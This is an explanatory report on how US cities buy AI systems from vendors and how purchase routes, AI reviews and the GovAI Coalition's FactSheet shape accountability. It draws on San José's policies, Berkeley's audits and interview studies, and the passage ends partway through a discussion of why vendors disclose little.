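# How City Procurement Shapes Accountability for Vendor-Built Public AI Systems

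## How a city buys AI and who answers for it

Procurement is how a government obtains goods or services from outside suppliers. In US cities it covers school buses, office paper and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. City departments use AI to translate documents, answer residents' questions, read license plates and manage traffic. Few cities write the software themselves. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that five had no capacity to build AI. They depend on vendors, the companies that supply AI systems, and a vendor may have licensed the underlying model from someone else. The purchase therefore largely determines what a city can learn about a system, what it can test, and what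 it can demand or refuse.

### The steps of a full purchase

Cities put AI through the same purchasing rules as everything else they buy. Those rules mostly predate AI, and their purpose is to get a fair price and prevent corruption. A purchase that takes the full competitive route runs through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A department identifies a problem that it wants a product to solve | The department, sometimes with information technology (IT) staff |
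| Request for proposals (RFP) | The city publishes its requirements and invites vendors to submit competing offers | Purchasing staff and the department, with technical requirements from IT |
| Scoring | Evaluators score each offer against the stated criteria | A committee of city employees |
| Negotiation | The city and the winning vendor settle price, duties and remedies | City lawyers, purchasing staff, the vendor |
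| Contract | Both parties sign | City officials and the vendor, after a council vote in some cities |
| Oversight | The city uses the system, checks the vendor's work and pays | The department, sometimes with IT staff |

Many purchases skip some of these stages, for instance because the price is low or because another government has already negotiated a contract.

Scoring proposals is a fairly mechanical process. A purchasing specialist showed Johnson and colleagues the file of a past IT purchase, in which ten employees were to score every proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The evaluators then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. IT staff commonly add requirements on security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software. This process suits ordinary programs, whose rules a developer writes by hand. An AI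 system usually learns its rules from data, so it is also important to check whether it can do the task and whether it still works on people who differ from those in the training data. City software reviews did not typically cover either question, and evaluators cannot score proposals on them if the RFP leaves them out.

Cities and vendors usually start negotiating from templates. All seven cities had a standard agreement for IT purchases, with terms on matters such as data security and the city's ownership of data, and vendors brought their own. The resulting terms could be poor. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that the contract allowed it five support calls. Cities were also at a disadvantage because they had to sign before they could use a system behind the vendor's paywall. Several employees regretted the terms only once harm had appeared, and cities often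 did not reopen a signed contract.

A council vote lets the public see a purchase before the city commits to it. Some cities require a vote on every contract, while in others staff can complete a purchase without one.

### What it means to answer for a system

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on the European Union, gives a standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is more useful here than the common, looser use of the word to mean good government. The forum might be a council, a court, an auditor or a journalist. Consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave the penalty to a legislature.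 But Bovens argues that if no consequence is possible, the actor is merely volunteering information.

This definition excludes merely publishing a document or consulting residents before a decision, though people often take both for accountability. Publication does not guarantee that any particular body will examine the document, and consultation comes too early because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

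A contract can create every part of such a relationship between a vendor and a city. The vendor is the actor and the city is the forum. For explanation, the city can require technical documentation and an account of how the system reaches its outputs. For judgment, it can reserve an audit right, which lets the city or its agent inspect the system, its records or its performance, and it can set a test that the system must pass before payment. Consequences can include withheld payment, compulsory repairs or termination. Some of this language already exists. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, describe standard clauses from the GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies that share AI policies and contract language. Under those clauses a vendor must keep a factsheet about its system accurate, explain how the system generates outputs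 and demonstrate that it manages bias effectively. (Doty works on AI for San José, the city that leads the coalition.)

Residents are not parties to the contract between a city and its AI vendor. If a license plate reader misreads a plate and police stop the wrong driver, the driver ordinarily cannot use the contract to invoke the city's audit right or demand the vendor's test results. The driver can seek to hold the city accountable through the council, the courts, the city auditor, the press or an election. But the city's ability to answer to residents depends heavily on the vendor's obligations to the city. For example, a police chief cannot tell the council why the reader fails on certain plates if the department never obtained the right to find out.

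Bovens is cautious about more direct routes to accountability. He notes that agencies increasingly report to interest groups and citizen panels, but that these groups often have no power to judge or sanction them. This matters for cities that hope an advisory board can replace contract rights.

### Why buying differs from building

A city that builds its own system employs the people who chose the training data, decided what the system should predict and ran the tests. A council member can summon them and ask about those decisions, although even developers cannot fully trace how a complex model reaches an output. When the city buys a system, those people work for the vendor, which also holds the model, much of the data and the test results.

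Polsky and Doty describe a public agency that was comparing bids for AI translation software. One vendor refused to disclose its accuracy figure, saying it was proprietary, even though the agency's whole task at that point was to compare the products' performance.

Longer supply chains make the difficulty worse. Emily Royall, who formerly led San Antonio's work on emerging technology, gives a hypothetical example in Planning Magazine's *The Powerful Tool Behind Your AI Buying Decisions*. A public works department hires a planning firm to help decide where to spend bond money. The firm brings in another vendor, whose AI grades the condition of every street in the metropolitan area. The results put the wealthiest neighborhoods first for repairs, and a council member asks why. Neither the department nor the planning firm built the model, and the department has no contract with the company that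 did. A search for undisclosed AI in the department's software purchases would have missed the model, because it came through a consulting contract.

Bovens uses "the problem of many hands" to describe cases where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Forums often solve this by holding the whole organization responsible. That is reasonable for a city, because the city itself decides to repair one street and not another, or sends an officer to a door. These remain the city's acts even when it buys the street grade or the alert from a company, and a city cannot transfer some duties by contract at all.

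### The policy choices inside a product

The missing information matters partly because many of the vendor's choices are not purely technical, as Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy*. Machine-learning systems contain decisions about goals, acceptable errors and whom to compare with whom. A government that buys a system adopts those decisions, often without knowing that anyone made them. They blame a "procurement mindset", in which officials treat the system as equipment for a job that someone else has already defined.

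For example, Amazon shipped its face recognition software, Rekognition, with a default confidence threshold of 80 percent, the minimum similarity at which it reports a match. Amazon's own guide recommended 99 percent or more for many law enforcement uses. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union tested the software at the default setting, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to people in an arrest database, and the errors fell disproportionately on African-American and Latino members. A lower threshold finds more suspects but also implicates more innocent people. Balancing the two is a matter of police policy, and a department that keeps the default leaves that decision to the vendor.

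Sometimes the choice is in the model itself. Dozens of US police departments, including Los Angeles's, adopted PredPol, which forecast crime with mathematics from seismology. Each crime raised the predicted chance of others nearby, as an earthquake produces aftershocks, and the effect faded with time and distance. This theory of how crime spreads may fit some offenses and not others, and the police records used to apply it miss whatever people do not report. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, departments adopted the product without any public process in which people could have raised such doubts.

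Mulligan and Bamberger's most detailed case concerns a state, Wisconsin, whose courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. A defendant named Loomis challenged its role in his sentence. The case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, but no court could establish how the software used gender, although using gender in sentencing raises constitutional issues. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about the tool's use of gender. Wisconsin also had not finished checking the tool against its own population, despite a report that urged it to do so.

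Purchasing rules do little to make such choices public. They promote competition, value and fair treatment of bidders, and they generally let only losing competitors challenge an award. The federal rulemaking statute exempts contracts from public notice and comment. Mulligan and Bamberger want governments to adopt a "policymaking mindset". Under this approach, agencies would give reasons for important design choices, draw on shared centers of technical expertise, publish impact assessments and prefer systems that let staff see and contest the values built into them.

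Mulligan and Bamberger's diagnosis is persuasive, but their remedy would be hard for a city to apply. The legal framework they propose comes largely from federal administrative law, which does not govern city purchases, so a city would have to write comparable duties into its own ordinances or purchasing policy. Reasoned deliberation also requires facts that vendors withhold. The proposal covers only systems that touch the substance of the relationship between citizen and state. That excludes a grammar checker, but officials would still have to decide whether it covers, for example, software that ranks pothole complaints. The answer probably depends on whether a low rank delays a repair by a week or means the pothole is never repaired.

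### The city's power as a buyer

A city that objects to a vendor's choices can pass an ordinance that binds companies whether or not they deal with the city, or it can use its power as a buyer and refuse to purchase, or purchase only on certain terms. US law gives cities much more freedom as buyers than as regulators, on the view that a government spending its own money is taking part in the market rather than governing it.

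The Supreme Court applied this distinction to a city in *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983). Boston's mayor had ordered that city residents make up at least half the workforce on city-funded construction projects. The Court upheld the order because Boston was acting as a participant in the market. A similar rule for every private building site would have faced serious constitutional objections, because it would have burdened commerce between states. Three years later, in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould*, the Court limited what states can do as buyers, ruling that Wisconsin could not refuse to buy from firms that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. It held that the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress had left to federal regulators.

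Neither case involved software, but the reasoning applies fairly well to it. A city can safely set conditions on the system it is buying, such as requiring the vendor to test it on local data, explain its outputs, and report changes to it. A city that refused to deal with a company because of how it treats its other customers would be closer to Wisconsin's position, at least where a federal law covers the same conduct.

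State purchasing law is the more immediate constraint. Cities get their powers from the state, and state statutes commonly set when a city must seek competing offers and how it must choose among them. New York's General Municipal Law, for example, requires cities to award most purchase contracts above a set price to the lowest responsible bidder, or to the best-value offer if the city has adopted that standard. A city that wants fairness testing must therefore write it into the RFP as a requirement or a scoring criterion. If it rejects the top-ranked offer for a reason it never announced, it risks a challenge from the bidder.

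A city can be legally free to refuse and still lack bargaining power. Royall argues that no single city has a large enough share of the market to set standards alone. Polsky and Doty are more hopeful, because vendors do not want to build different products for Los Angeles and San Francisco, and a common set of demands from many agencies would suit both sides. The two views are compatible, and both give cities a reason to buy on shared terms.

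### Federal moves to override state and local rules

Since December 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. The president cannot override state laws by executive order; only Congress can (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). In the order he signed on December 11, 2025, Trump therefore told White House advisers to prepare legislation. The order barred them from proposing to override state laws on certain subjects, including "State government procurement and use of AI" (DLA Piper, 2025). A leaked earlier draft had no such exemption (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

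The exemption helps cities, but it names state government and not local government. Because cities act under state authority, the natural reading includes them, though a court might have to confirm this. The exemption also applies only to the proposed legislation. The same order directed officials to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state legislation, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025). Such a standard would probably not affect a disclosure term in a city contract, because a contract term is not legislation.

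Congress has considered several proposals to override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such laws differ from a city's rules about what it will buy. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since December 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November.

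None of these proposals is law. As of early December 2026, no federal AI statute stops a US city from setting conditions on the AI it buys, and the administration's stated policy is to leave state purchasing alone. This freedom depends on political decisions, though. The market-participant cases protect a city's purchasing choices where Congress has been silent, but a future bill that overrode every state and local "requirement" on AI, with no exemption for purchasing, could also override contract terms.

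## Purchase routes and the reviews they trigger

Much of the AI in city offices bypasses the city's purchasing rules and the protection they provide. An employee may pay for a subscription with a city card, a company may give its software away, or a supplier may add AI to a program the city already uses. Each route involves different employees and gives them more or less room to ask questions or change the terms.

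### What city employees reported

The main evidence on these routes is an interview study that Johnson and colleagues published in June 2025. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each. They began with their own professional contacts, which helped staff speak openly, and asked those contacts to introduce colleagues. Seven of the eight cities they invited took part. Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments, and a few were purchasing specialists. The researchers asked them to describe a purchase involving AI and how it differed from an ordinary technology purchase. Where they could, they checked the answers against the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates.

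All seven cities already used AI from vendors. The central finding is that most AI came in without a formal solicitation such as an RFP. This finding rests on employees' accounts, not a count of purchases, and employees did not always know what their city had bought. One said that the city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues in the same city said that it had. The finding is plausible for the number of tools, since free and cheap ones are so common. It does not show that most of the money was spent without competition, or that most of the systems that could seriously harm a resident were acquired that way, though some were.

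The sample leans toward big cities. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people and only three in cities of fewer than 200,000, although most US local governments are small. The researchers interviewed no vendors or residents, so the accounts of uncooperative companies come only from the cities' side. Because the researchers promised anonymity, nobody outside the team can check a story against a city's records. The interviews also took place early in cities' work on AI oversight. The GovAI Coalition released its first templates in March 2024, halfway through the interviews, and several cities were running their first AI risk assessments. The purchasing habits the interviewees describe are decades old and have probably changed less since then than the AI rules have.

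### Seven ways in

| Route | Checks that normally apply | Checks that normally drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Full RFP | Published requirements, scored offers, a negotiated contract, sometimes a council vote | None by rule, but questions about AI appear only if staff write them |
| Purchase under a cost threshold | The department's own approval, a few price quotes in some cities | Public competition, negotiation, often any review by IT or purchasing staff |
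| Cooperative contract | Another government's competition, sometimes a council vote | The city's own requirements and scoring, usually negotiation |
| Sole-source or emergency purchase | A written justification, senior sign-off, a negotiated contract | Comparison with other vendors |
| Free tool | The city's rules for staff, if it has any | Every check that depends on spending |
| Donation | Gift rules, if the city has any | In some cities, purchasing review and the council vote |
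| AI added to existing software | Whatever the contract provides about changes | New competition, new review, new vote |

San José opened a full competition in October 2025 to find a generative AI platform for 7,000 employees, according to *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* (2025). The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires finance staff to ask bidders to disclose any use of AI. A city without such a rule may never learn that the winning product contains an AI model, even if it runs the competition correctly.

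A cost threshold is the price below which staff may buy without competition or central review. For services in Berkeley, staff need three verbal quotes under $5,000, three written quotes from $5,000 to $50,000, and a formal competition above $50,000, according to the Berkeley City Auditor's *City Contracts* (2026). One purchasing director told Johnson and colleagues that thresholds exist to sort purchases by risk, using price as a proxy. Price is a tolerable proxy for trucks and office paper but a poor one for AI, because a free tool can still collect sensitive data. An IT leader recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool without proper consent for data collection, which could have passed residents' information to the vendor. The leader's department often learned of cheap tools only after someone had bought them.

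Free tools are even harder to catch because there is no payment to notice. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) tell staff to avoid consumer AI tools unless the city has formally vetted them, keep city data out of them, and record the tools they use in a city inventory. The city relies almost entirely on employees to follow these rules.

Donations can bring in far more consequential systems. In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using predictive software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to decide where to send officers. According to *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025), Palantir had donated the software, so the deal never went through the checks that apply to purchases, including council debate and approval, and council members did not know that the partnership existed. In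 principle, cities can easily close this gap. One interviewee's city sends anything involving a company through central review, including gifts, and attaches a contract and a defined scope of work to each.

Cooperative purchasing, also called piggybacking, means buying under a contract that another government has already negotiated after running a competition. This saves time and can lower prices. Kim and Kesari's *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026) analyzed a dataset of state AI contracts and found that more than four in five used this route. Cities use it heavily too, and a dispute in Berkeley shows that the final buyer may benefit little from the original competition.

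Berkeley's police use Flock Safety license plate readers, cameras that photograph passing cars and identify their plates with AI. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's memo *Surveillance Technology Procurement* (2026) describes how the city bought them. In July 2023 the city council accepted a report that compared the technology with one alternative, more police resources, but not with any rival product. The police then worked with Flock to find a suitable cooperative contract, and the council approved the purchase that October. The board, a civilian oversight body that had already raised concerns about the company, traced the purchase to a contract for general cloud software, but city staff later named a different contract.

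In a September 2025 request to buy Flock video cameras, Berkeley's city manager argued that another body had already held the competition, which satisfied the city's rules and ensured fair pricing. The board objected to the newer cooperative contract that the city proposed to use for an expansion, partly because its solicitation was for "Weapons and Threat Detection Equipment, Services, and Other Solutions" and Flock's license plate readers were added to the price list only nine months after the award. That objection is debatable, since Flock had offered the readers in its original response. The board's stronger objection was that Flock had insisted on replacing the standard terms with its own agreement, so Berkeley would sign terms that the competition had not evaluated.

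Departments have reason to prefer this route because a formal RFP in Berkeley takes at least 60 days and needs two council votes, one before the city publishes it and one to award the contract.

A sole-source purchase skips competition on the ground that only one vendor can supply the product, and an emergency purchase skips it because there is no time. Berkeley's current manual also lets the city skip competition when a product is too deeply embedded in its infrastructure to replace every five to seven years. Software vendors can meet that condition more easily the longer a city stays with them. In all three cases, the general services manager and the city manager must sign a waiver, or the council must approve. The city still negotiates a contract and can ask for AI terms, but the vendor knows it has no competitor. Kim and Kesari report that state-level emergency exemptions leave matters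 such as bias testing unexamined.

The last route needs no new purchase, because vendors add AI to products that cities already pay for, sometimes without telling them. Six of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed had struggled to switch off AI features in software their cities could not do without, and two said vendors had refused to let the city opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but few cities could drop their office software or police records system so easily. A renewal gives the city a chance to decide, but AI may be one item in a large package. Sacramento's $17.7 million renewal with the police equipment company Axon covers body cameras, AI video tools and drone detection together (Wu, 2026, *Sacramento's $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools*).

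### How often ordinary buying skips competition

Cities also avoid competition for purchases unrelated to AI. The Berkeley City Auditor reviewed the contracts the city executed in fiscal year 2024 and found no documented competition for 94 of 218. Those 94 were worth about $43 million and the others $102 million, so roughly 30 percent of Berkeley's contract dollars had no documented competition. That matches the median in a survey by NIGP, a professional institute for public purchasing, which suggests that Berkeley is typical.

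The figures cover contracts of every kind and do not separate out software. They also count piggybacked contracts as competitive, which is fair in the sense that somebody compared prices. But Berkeley itself did not set requirements and compare products against them for those contracts, so the share of contracts that skipped this step must be higher than 43 percent.

The auditor also reviewed the reasons staff gave for waiving competition and found that, in 38 percent of cases, city managers had approved waivers that did not clearly meet the city's criteria. The human resources department, for example, obtained three waivers for the same kind of study from three different firms, which showed that it could have asked all three for quotes. Another department wanted to keep a lobbying firm because the firm knew the city and had worked well with it. An incumbent software vendor can nearly always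 make the same argument, because it understands the city's setup better than its rivals do.

Service contracts that started at or below the $50,000 threshold and later exceeded it through amendments grew by an average of $218,026 without new competition. An AI pilot could easily grow the same way. A council vote does not guarantee competition either. Council resolutions authorized only 26 of the 94 contracts, but those 26 accounted for most of the money.

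Part of the cause was legal, because Berkeley required competition for services only in its Purchasing Manual, which is staff policy. The auditor recommended writing the requirement into the municipal code. In April 2026 a councilmember proposed an ordinance to do this for service contracts above $100,000, according to a budget committee agenda (City of Berkeley, 2026). That is twice the manual's threshold, so only the manual would require competition for contracts between the two amounts. A subscription bought on a purchasing card would fall far below both.

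### The separate AI review

Because so many purchases avoid the formal process, some cities conduct an AI review, an internal risk check separate from the scoring of bids. Three of the seven cities in the interview study had one. Employees start the review by filling out a form or contacting IT specialists, and a city can require it for a free trial as well as a million-dollar contract.

The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024) gives the fullest public description of such a review. It has seven steps:

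1. **Request.** A department that wants an AI system describes its purpose, data and expected benefits to the city's Digital Privacy Officer. A vendor's update to a product already in use can also start a review.
2. **Risk analysis.** The officer judges whether the system is low, medium or high risk. Low-risk systems do not need the full review.
3. **Assessment.** The department completes an impact assessment, which covers matters such as who has the authority to stop the system and how the service would continue without it. The vendor completes the AI FactSheet, a standard form about the system's data, performance and weaknesses.
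4. **Public engagement.** If the risk or the public interest is significant, the officer seeks out residents in person, particularly those whom language or poor internet access keeps from commenting online.
5. **Decision.** The privacy officer and the cybersecurity office approve the proposal, reject it or ask for changes. Riskier proposals may also need the council's approval.
6. **Preparation.** The city publishes the forms, adds the system to a public inventory, and arranges training for the staff who will use it. Riskier systems also need written rules for handling data.
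7. **Monitoring.** For systems with such rules, the department reports each year on measures such as accuracy, effectiveness and cost.

The risk level depends on whether people can opt out of the system and how badly it could harm them. To judge the harm, the officer considers whether the system makes decisions or only forecasts, how closely people supervise it, what part of life it affects, how long the effect lasts and whether the city can undo it. Software that matches residents to appointment slots is low risk. Recruiting software that recommends jobs to candidates is medium risk if people make the hiring decisions. Real-time facial recognition and software that recommends criminal sentences are high risk.

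The risk levels depend heavily on the promise that a person makes the final decision. The handbook's examples of medium risk include a model that evaluates loan applications while loan officers make the final choice. If the loan officers accept nearly every recommendation, applicants are in much the same position as under an automatic system. A smaller weakness is that the officer who assigns the risk level does so before the vendor's FactSheet arrives, even though known accuracy is one mark of a low-risk system. The handbook advises choosing the higher level when in doubt, which addresses this problem if the officer follows the advice.

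San José also instructs staff to ask whether outside consultants are using AI on the city's behalf, which would reveal the model in Royall's street-repair example.

Other agencies can copy San José's process using the GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template that reuses the city's text and leaves a blank for the agency's name. According to Kim and Kesari, San José's privacy office has no dedicated budget line, which should reassure smaller cities, although they may have nobody on staff who could fill the officer's role.

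A review can miss purchases that nobody reports. One interviewed city built its review into its online purchasing system, and an IT analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI that came through it. Most of the other cities had no such central system, and their IT staff became involved only once a formal solicitation began. In one city, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting IT at all.

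### Reviewers who can refuse and reviewers who advise

Vendors often give reviewers reason to refuse a purchase. Many of the employees' stories were about companies that would not share basic facts, often claiming they were intellectual property. Vendors declined to answer questions in RFPs or to complete FactSheets. Three employees asked for accuracy figures by demographic group but did not get them, and two could not find out whether the vendor would train its models on city data. Some vendors were forthcoming. A drone company explained the conditions in which its autonomous system performed poorly, and the city wrote its usage rules to avoid flying the drones in them.

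When a vendor refused to disclose information, the outcome depended on the reviewer's authority. One IT director, whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca, worked in a city where council policy made the AI review a required approval. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she ended the purchase. The policy classed that answer as unacceptable, so she did not have to persuade the department that wanted the product. In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. In many cities, the risk assessment had no immediate consequence.

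San José's reviewers can reject proposals, and the city publishes some of their decisions. The city's *Privacy in Practice* lists four proposals that the Digital Privacy Officer rejected under the city's privacy policy. One vendor wanted to identify and track homeless people with cameras in public places. Another offered to pay the city $10,000 to put bands on schoolchildren that would track their health and location. A rule that applied only to spending would not have covered that offer. The officer also rejected a free-standing pilot of camera-equipped light poles because the system handled video insecurely, and a plan to put the city's license plate data in a vendor's database open to other police agencies.

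The same authority lets the officer approve a proposal with conditions. For example, the transportation department may use AI cameras to study dangerous intersections if it records no sound and keeps only short clips. The list is selective and omits vendors' names and most dates, so it does not show how often the officer refuses proposals or whether departments ever get around a refusal.

A third arrangement splits authority by risk level. Under San Rafael's *AI Use Policy* (2025), the digital services director sets the risk level and can approve low-risk tools alone. For medium- and high-risk tools, a group that includes the city clerk, the risk manager and the assistant city managers reviews the request and advises the city manager. The hardest decisions therefore go to an official who can overrule any department head. But the city manager also answers for budgets and services, and may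 give more weight to promised savings than a privacy officer would.

Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI reviewers explicit power to reject a system because of the harm it could do. This is a sound proposal, since a vendor has little reason to answer a reviewer who cannot affect the sale. The power is most useful before the city signs a contract, because once the city depends on a product, a reviewer who objects to a new feature may have to choose between accepting it and shutting down a service.

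### One chatbot bought three ways

Suppose a housing department wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about repairs and rent assistance. A small pilot costs $400 a month, and a citywide version of the same product costs $90,000 a year.

If the department starts the pilot with a purchasing card, it pays $4,800 a year, and Berkeley's thresholds require three verbal quotes. An employee accepts the vendor's standard terms online, and those terms govern what happens to the addresses, incomes and landlord disputes that tenants type in. The city's information about the chatbot comes from the vendor's website and sales staff, and the IT department may not know the chatbot exists. If the chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for rent assistance, the city may have no right to the conversation records that would show how many others got the same answer. The city's only real power is to cancel,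 which is quick and cheap with a monthly subscription.

With a cooperative contract, the department buys the citywide version under an agreement that another government negotiated for cloud software. City lawyers and finance staff now know about the purchase, and in some cities the council votes on it. The agreement probably covers price and data security, which matter to buyers of any software. The accuracy of the chatbot's answers was examined only if the first government asked about it, and its evaluators may have been comparing file storage. The city could ask the vendor for extra terms before signing, but cities that use another government's contract often do not.

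With an RFP, the city can require each bidder to answer 200 real questions from tenants, in every language the department serves, and have housing staff grade the answers. It can reject a vendor that will not say how it uses tenants' data, and write the winning vendor's promises into the contract. These steps take months, and they happen only if someone thinks to require them. One team in the interview study bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give residents false information, a well-known fault of such systems.

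Requiring an AI review on all three routes would reduce the differences in what the city knows about the systems it buys. San José's handbook uses a similar example, a chatbot built on ChatGPT that tells residents how to apply for welfare programs, and leaves open whether it is medium or high risk. Either rating leads to an impact assessment and a FactSheet, however the department pays. The review would do less to reduce the differences in what the city controls. A completed FactSheet does not change the online terms that the employee accepted, so a reviewer who finds those terms unsafe for tenants' data would have to refuse the card purchase or require the department to buy the chatbot under a contract.

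## What vendors disclose before a sale

San José's AI review relies on what vendors write in the AI FactSheet. The form exists because, in 2023, companies hesitated to tell the city's privacy and AI staff how their products used data and protected privacy. Staff at other agencies had the same trouble. San José proposed that they work together, and about 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. The group went public on March 13, 2024, with an open letter, a set of AI policy templates and the FactSheet.

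### A coalition of buyers

A shared form gives agencies more bargaining power than a single city has. The GovAI Coalition grew quickly, reaching more than 850 agencies and 2,500 individual members by August 2025, by its own count, and more than 900 agencies and 3,000 members in several countries by April 2026. That is still a small share of the tens of thousands of local governments in the United States. Each agency also decides for itself whether to reject a vendor that leaves the form blank.

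On April 7, 2026, the San José City Council voted unanimously to turn the Coalition into an independent nonprofit. City staff expected the change to take about nine months, until around the start of 2027. In the meantime, a fiscal sponsor, an existing organization that handles a project's money, is to support the Coalition, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. No city, including San José, will have a reserved seat on the new board. Funding was a large part of the reason for the change. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation pays for the transition, but other foundations were unwilling to give while a city ran the Coalition, San José Spotlight reported. Volunteers have done most of the work so far, and a board member from San Diego said that a nonprofit could hire dedicated staff.

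Independence also brings a risk, because the companies that would gain most from the Coalition's approval could offer to fund it. The board will consist of public officials, and Kim and Kesari report that vendors may not sit on the procurement committee. Those rules will matter more once the Coalition has to raise its own money.

### The questions on the FactSheet

The original form has 23 fields. Two are for the names of the vendor and the system, 15 describe the system, and six form a short questionnaire about its possible harms. A later version, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, adds a field for data protection standards and certifications. Vendors answer in their own words. These ten fields matter most to a buyer:

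| Field | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Each function separately, with the settings a city can change and their defaults |
| Training data | Where the data came from, the places and people it covers, and the vendor's right to use it |
| Test data | The number of test cases, who chose them, and the conditions of the test |
| Update procedure | How often the model changes, and whether a city can stay on the old version |
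| Performance metrics | Each measure, its current value, and a way for the city to track it in use |
| Bias | Error rates for different groups of people, and any groups the vendor has not tested |
| Poor conditions | Specific situations that cause errors, such as night-time images or questions in two languages |
| Explanation | The reason for an output that a caseworker or an affected resident would see |
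| Independent study | The tester's name, the method and the full results |
| Reporting problems | A contact, and a way to review the system's past outputs |

Police departments would have learned about the 80 percent threshold in Amazon's face recognition software from a good answer about default settings. But the form doesn't require vendors to name the company that supplies their model, only to describe its type, such as a large language model. It also has no field that directly covers whether the vendor will train its models on the city's data, which some of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed had been unable to find out. A city can add both questions at no cost.

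San José's first version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with a sample completed for a fictional vendor. The sample draws on an IBM document about software that identifies sounds in audio clips. Some of its answers are very good. The vendor admits that most of its training clips contain voices or music and that nobody has evaluated the resulting bias. It also warns that the software makes mistakes on noisy clips and on clips with more than two kinds of sound.

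The vendor's answer about performance is precise, but most buyers would need help to interpret it. For the same model, the vendor reports an "area under the curve" of 0.968, which looks nearly perfect, and a "mean average precision" of 0.357, which looks like failure. The area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a clip containing a given sound above a clip without it. Mean average precision depends on how many of the model's top-ranked clips contain the sound, which can be few for rare sounds even when the overall ranking is good. A city that wants to detect gunshots would care more about mean average precision.

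Other answers in the sample give the buyer no useful information. The vendor says it has tested the system "in X,Y,Z conditions" and will provide an independent study on request. In the box for reporting problems, the vendor describes a web portal with charts of transit performance. Because these answers appear in the Coalition's own model, real vendors could reasonably think them acceptable.

### What 39 completed FactSheets contained

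The best evidence on how vendors use the form comes from *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the Coalition by October 2025, including some that are not public. It also draws on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, most of them cities.

The researchers scored the FactSheets with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit. An answer earns 1 point if it contains little or no relevant information, 2 if it contains some, and 3 if it is specific. Two researchers scored each answer separately and resolved disagreements by discussion.

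Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning the top score. On training data, 22 earned the lowest score, ten the middle one and seven the top. In one of the 22, the vendor said only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and in another the vendor mentioned "tens of thousands of images". A middle-scoring chatbot vendor said it trained on pages its government customers had already published. In a top-scoring answer, a company that sells AI writing help disclosed that it trains on text from individual free accounts after removing identifying details. This matters to a city because an employee who drafts a letter on a free account may be supplying training data.

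Performance was the weakest area. Twenty-one FactSheets reported no results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. No vendor earned the top score on performance metrics, which requires both results and a description of the test. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products even when both vendors gave figures. Some vendors reported business benefits instead. One reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report, which does not show whether the reports are correct.

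The rubric measures how much a vendor discloses but not whether the disclosure is true, so a vendor that invented a detailed test would outscore one that admitted it had not run any. The scorers were also experts in AI evaluation, and a purchasing specialist would probably learn less from the same answers.

It is hard to tell how well the results represent the market. These vendors had chosen to join a coalition that promotes disclosure, so other companies may disclose less. But they were filling in a form for a general registry. A company competing for a specific contract has more to gain from a full answer, and may give one if the city scores it. All nine vendor interviewees worked for firms with at most 200 employees, and one ran a company alone. Their explanations may not apply to the large software companies that supply much of what cities use.

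### Why vendors hold back

Vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues several reasons for disclosing little. Some feared the legal consequences of putting details in writing. Many expected that anything they sent to a government would become public under records laws, and that a rival could then read it. "Everything's FOIAed," one said, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Small firms worried most, since they often have no lawyers to tell them what is safe to disclose.

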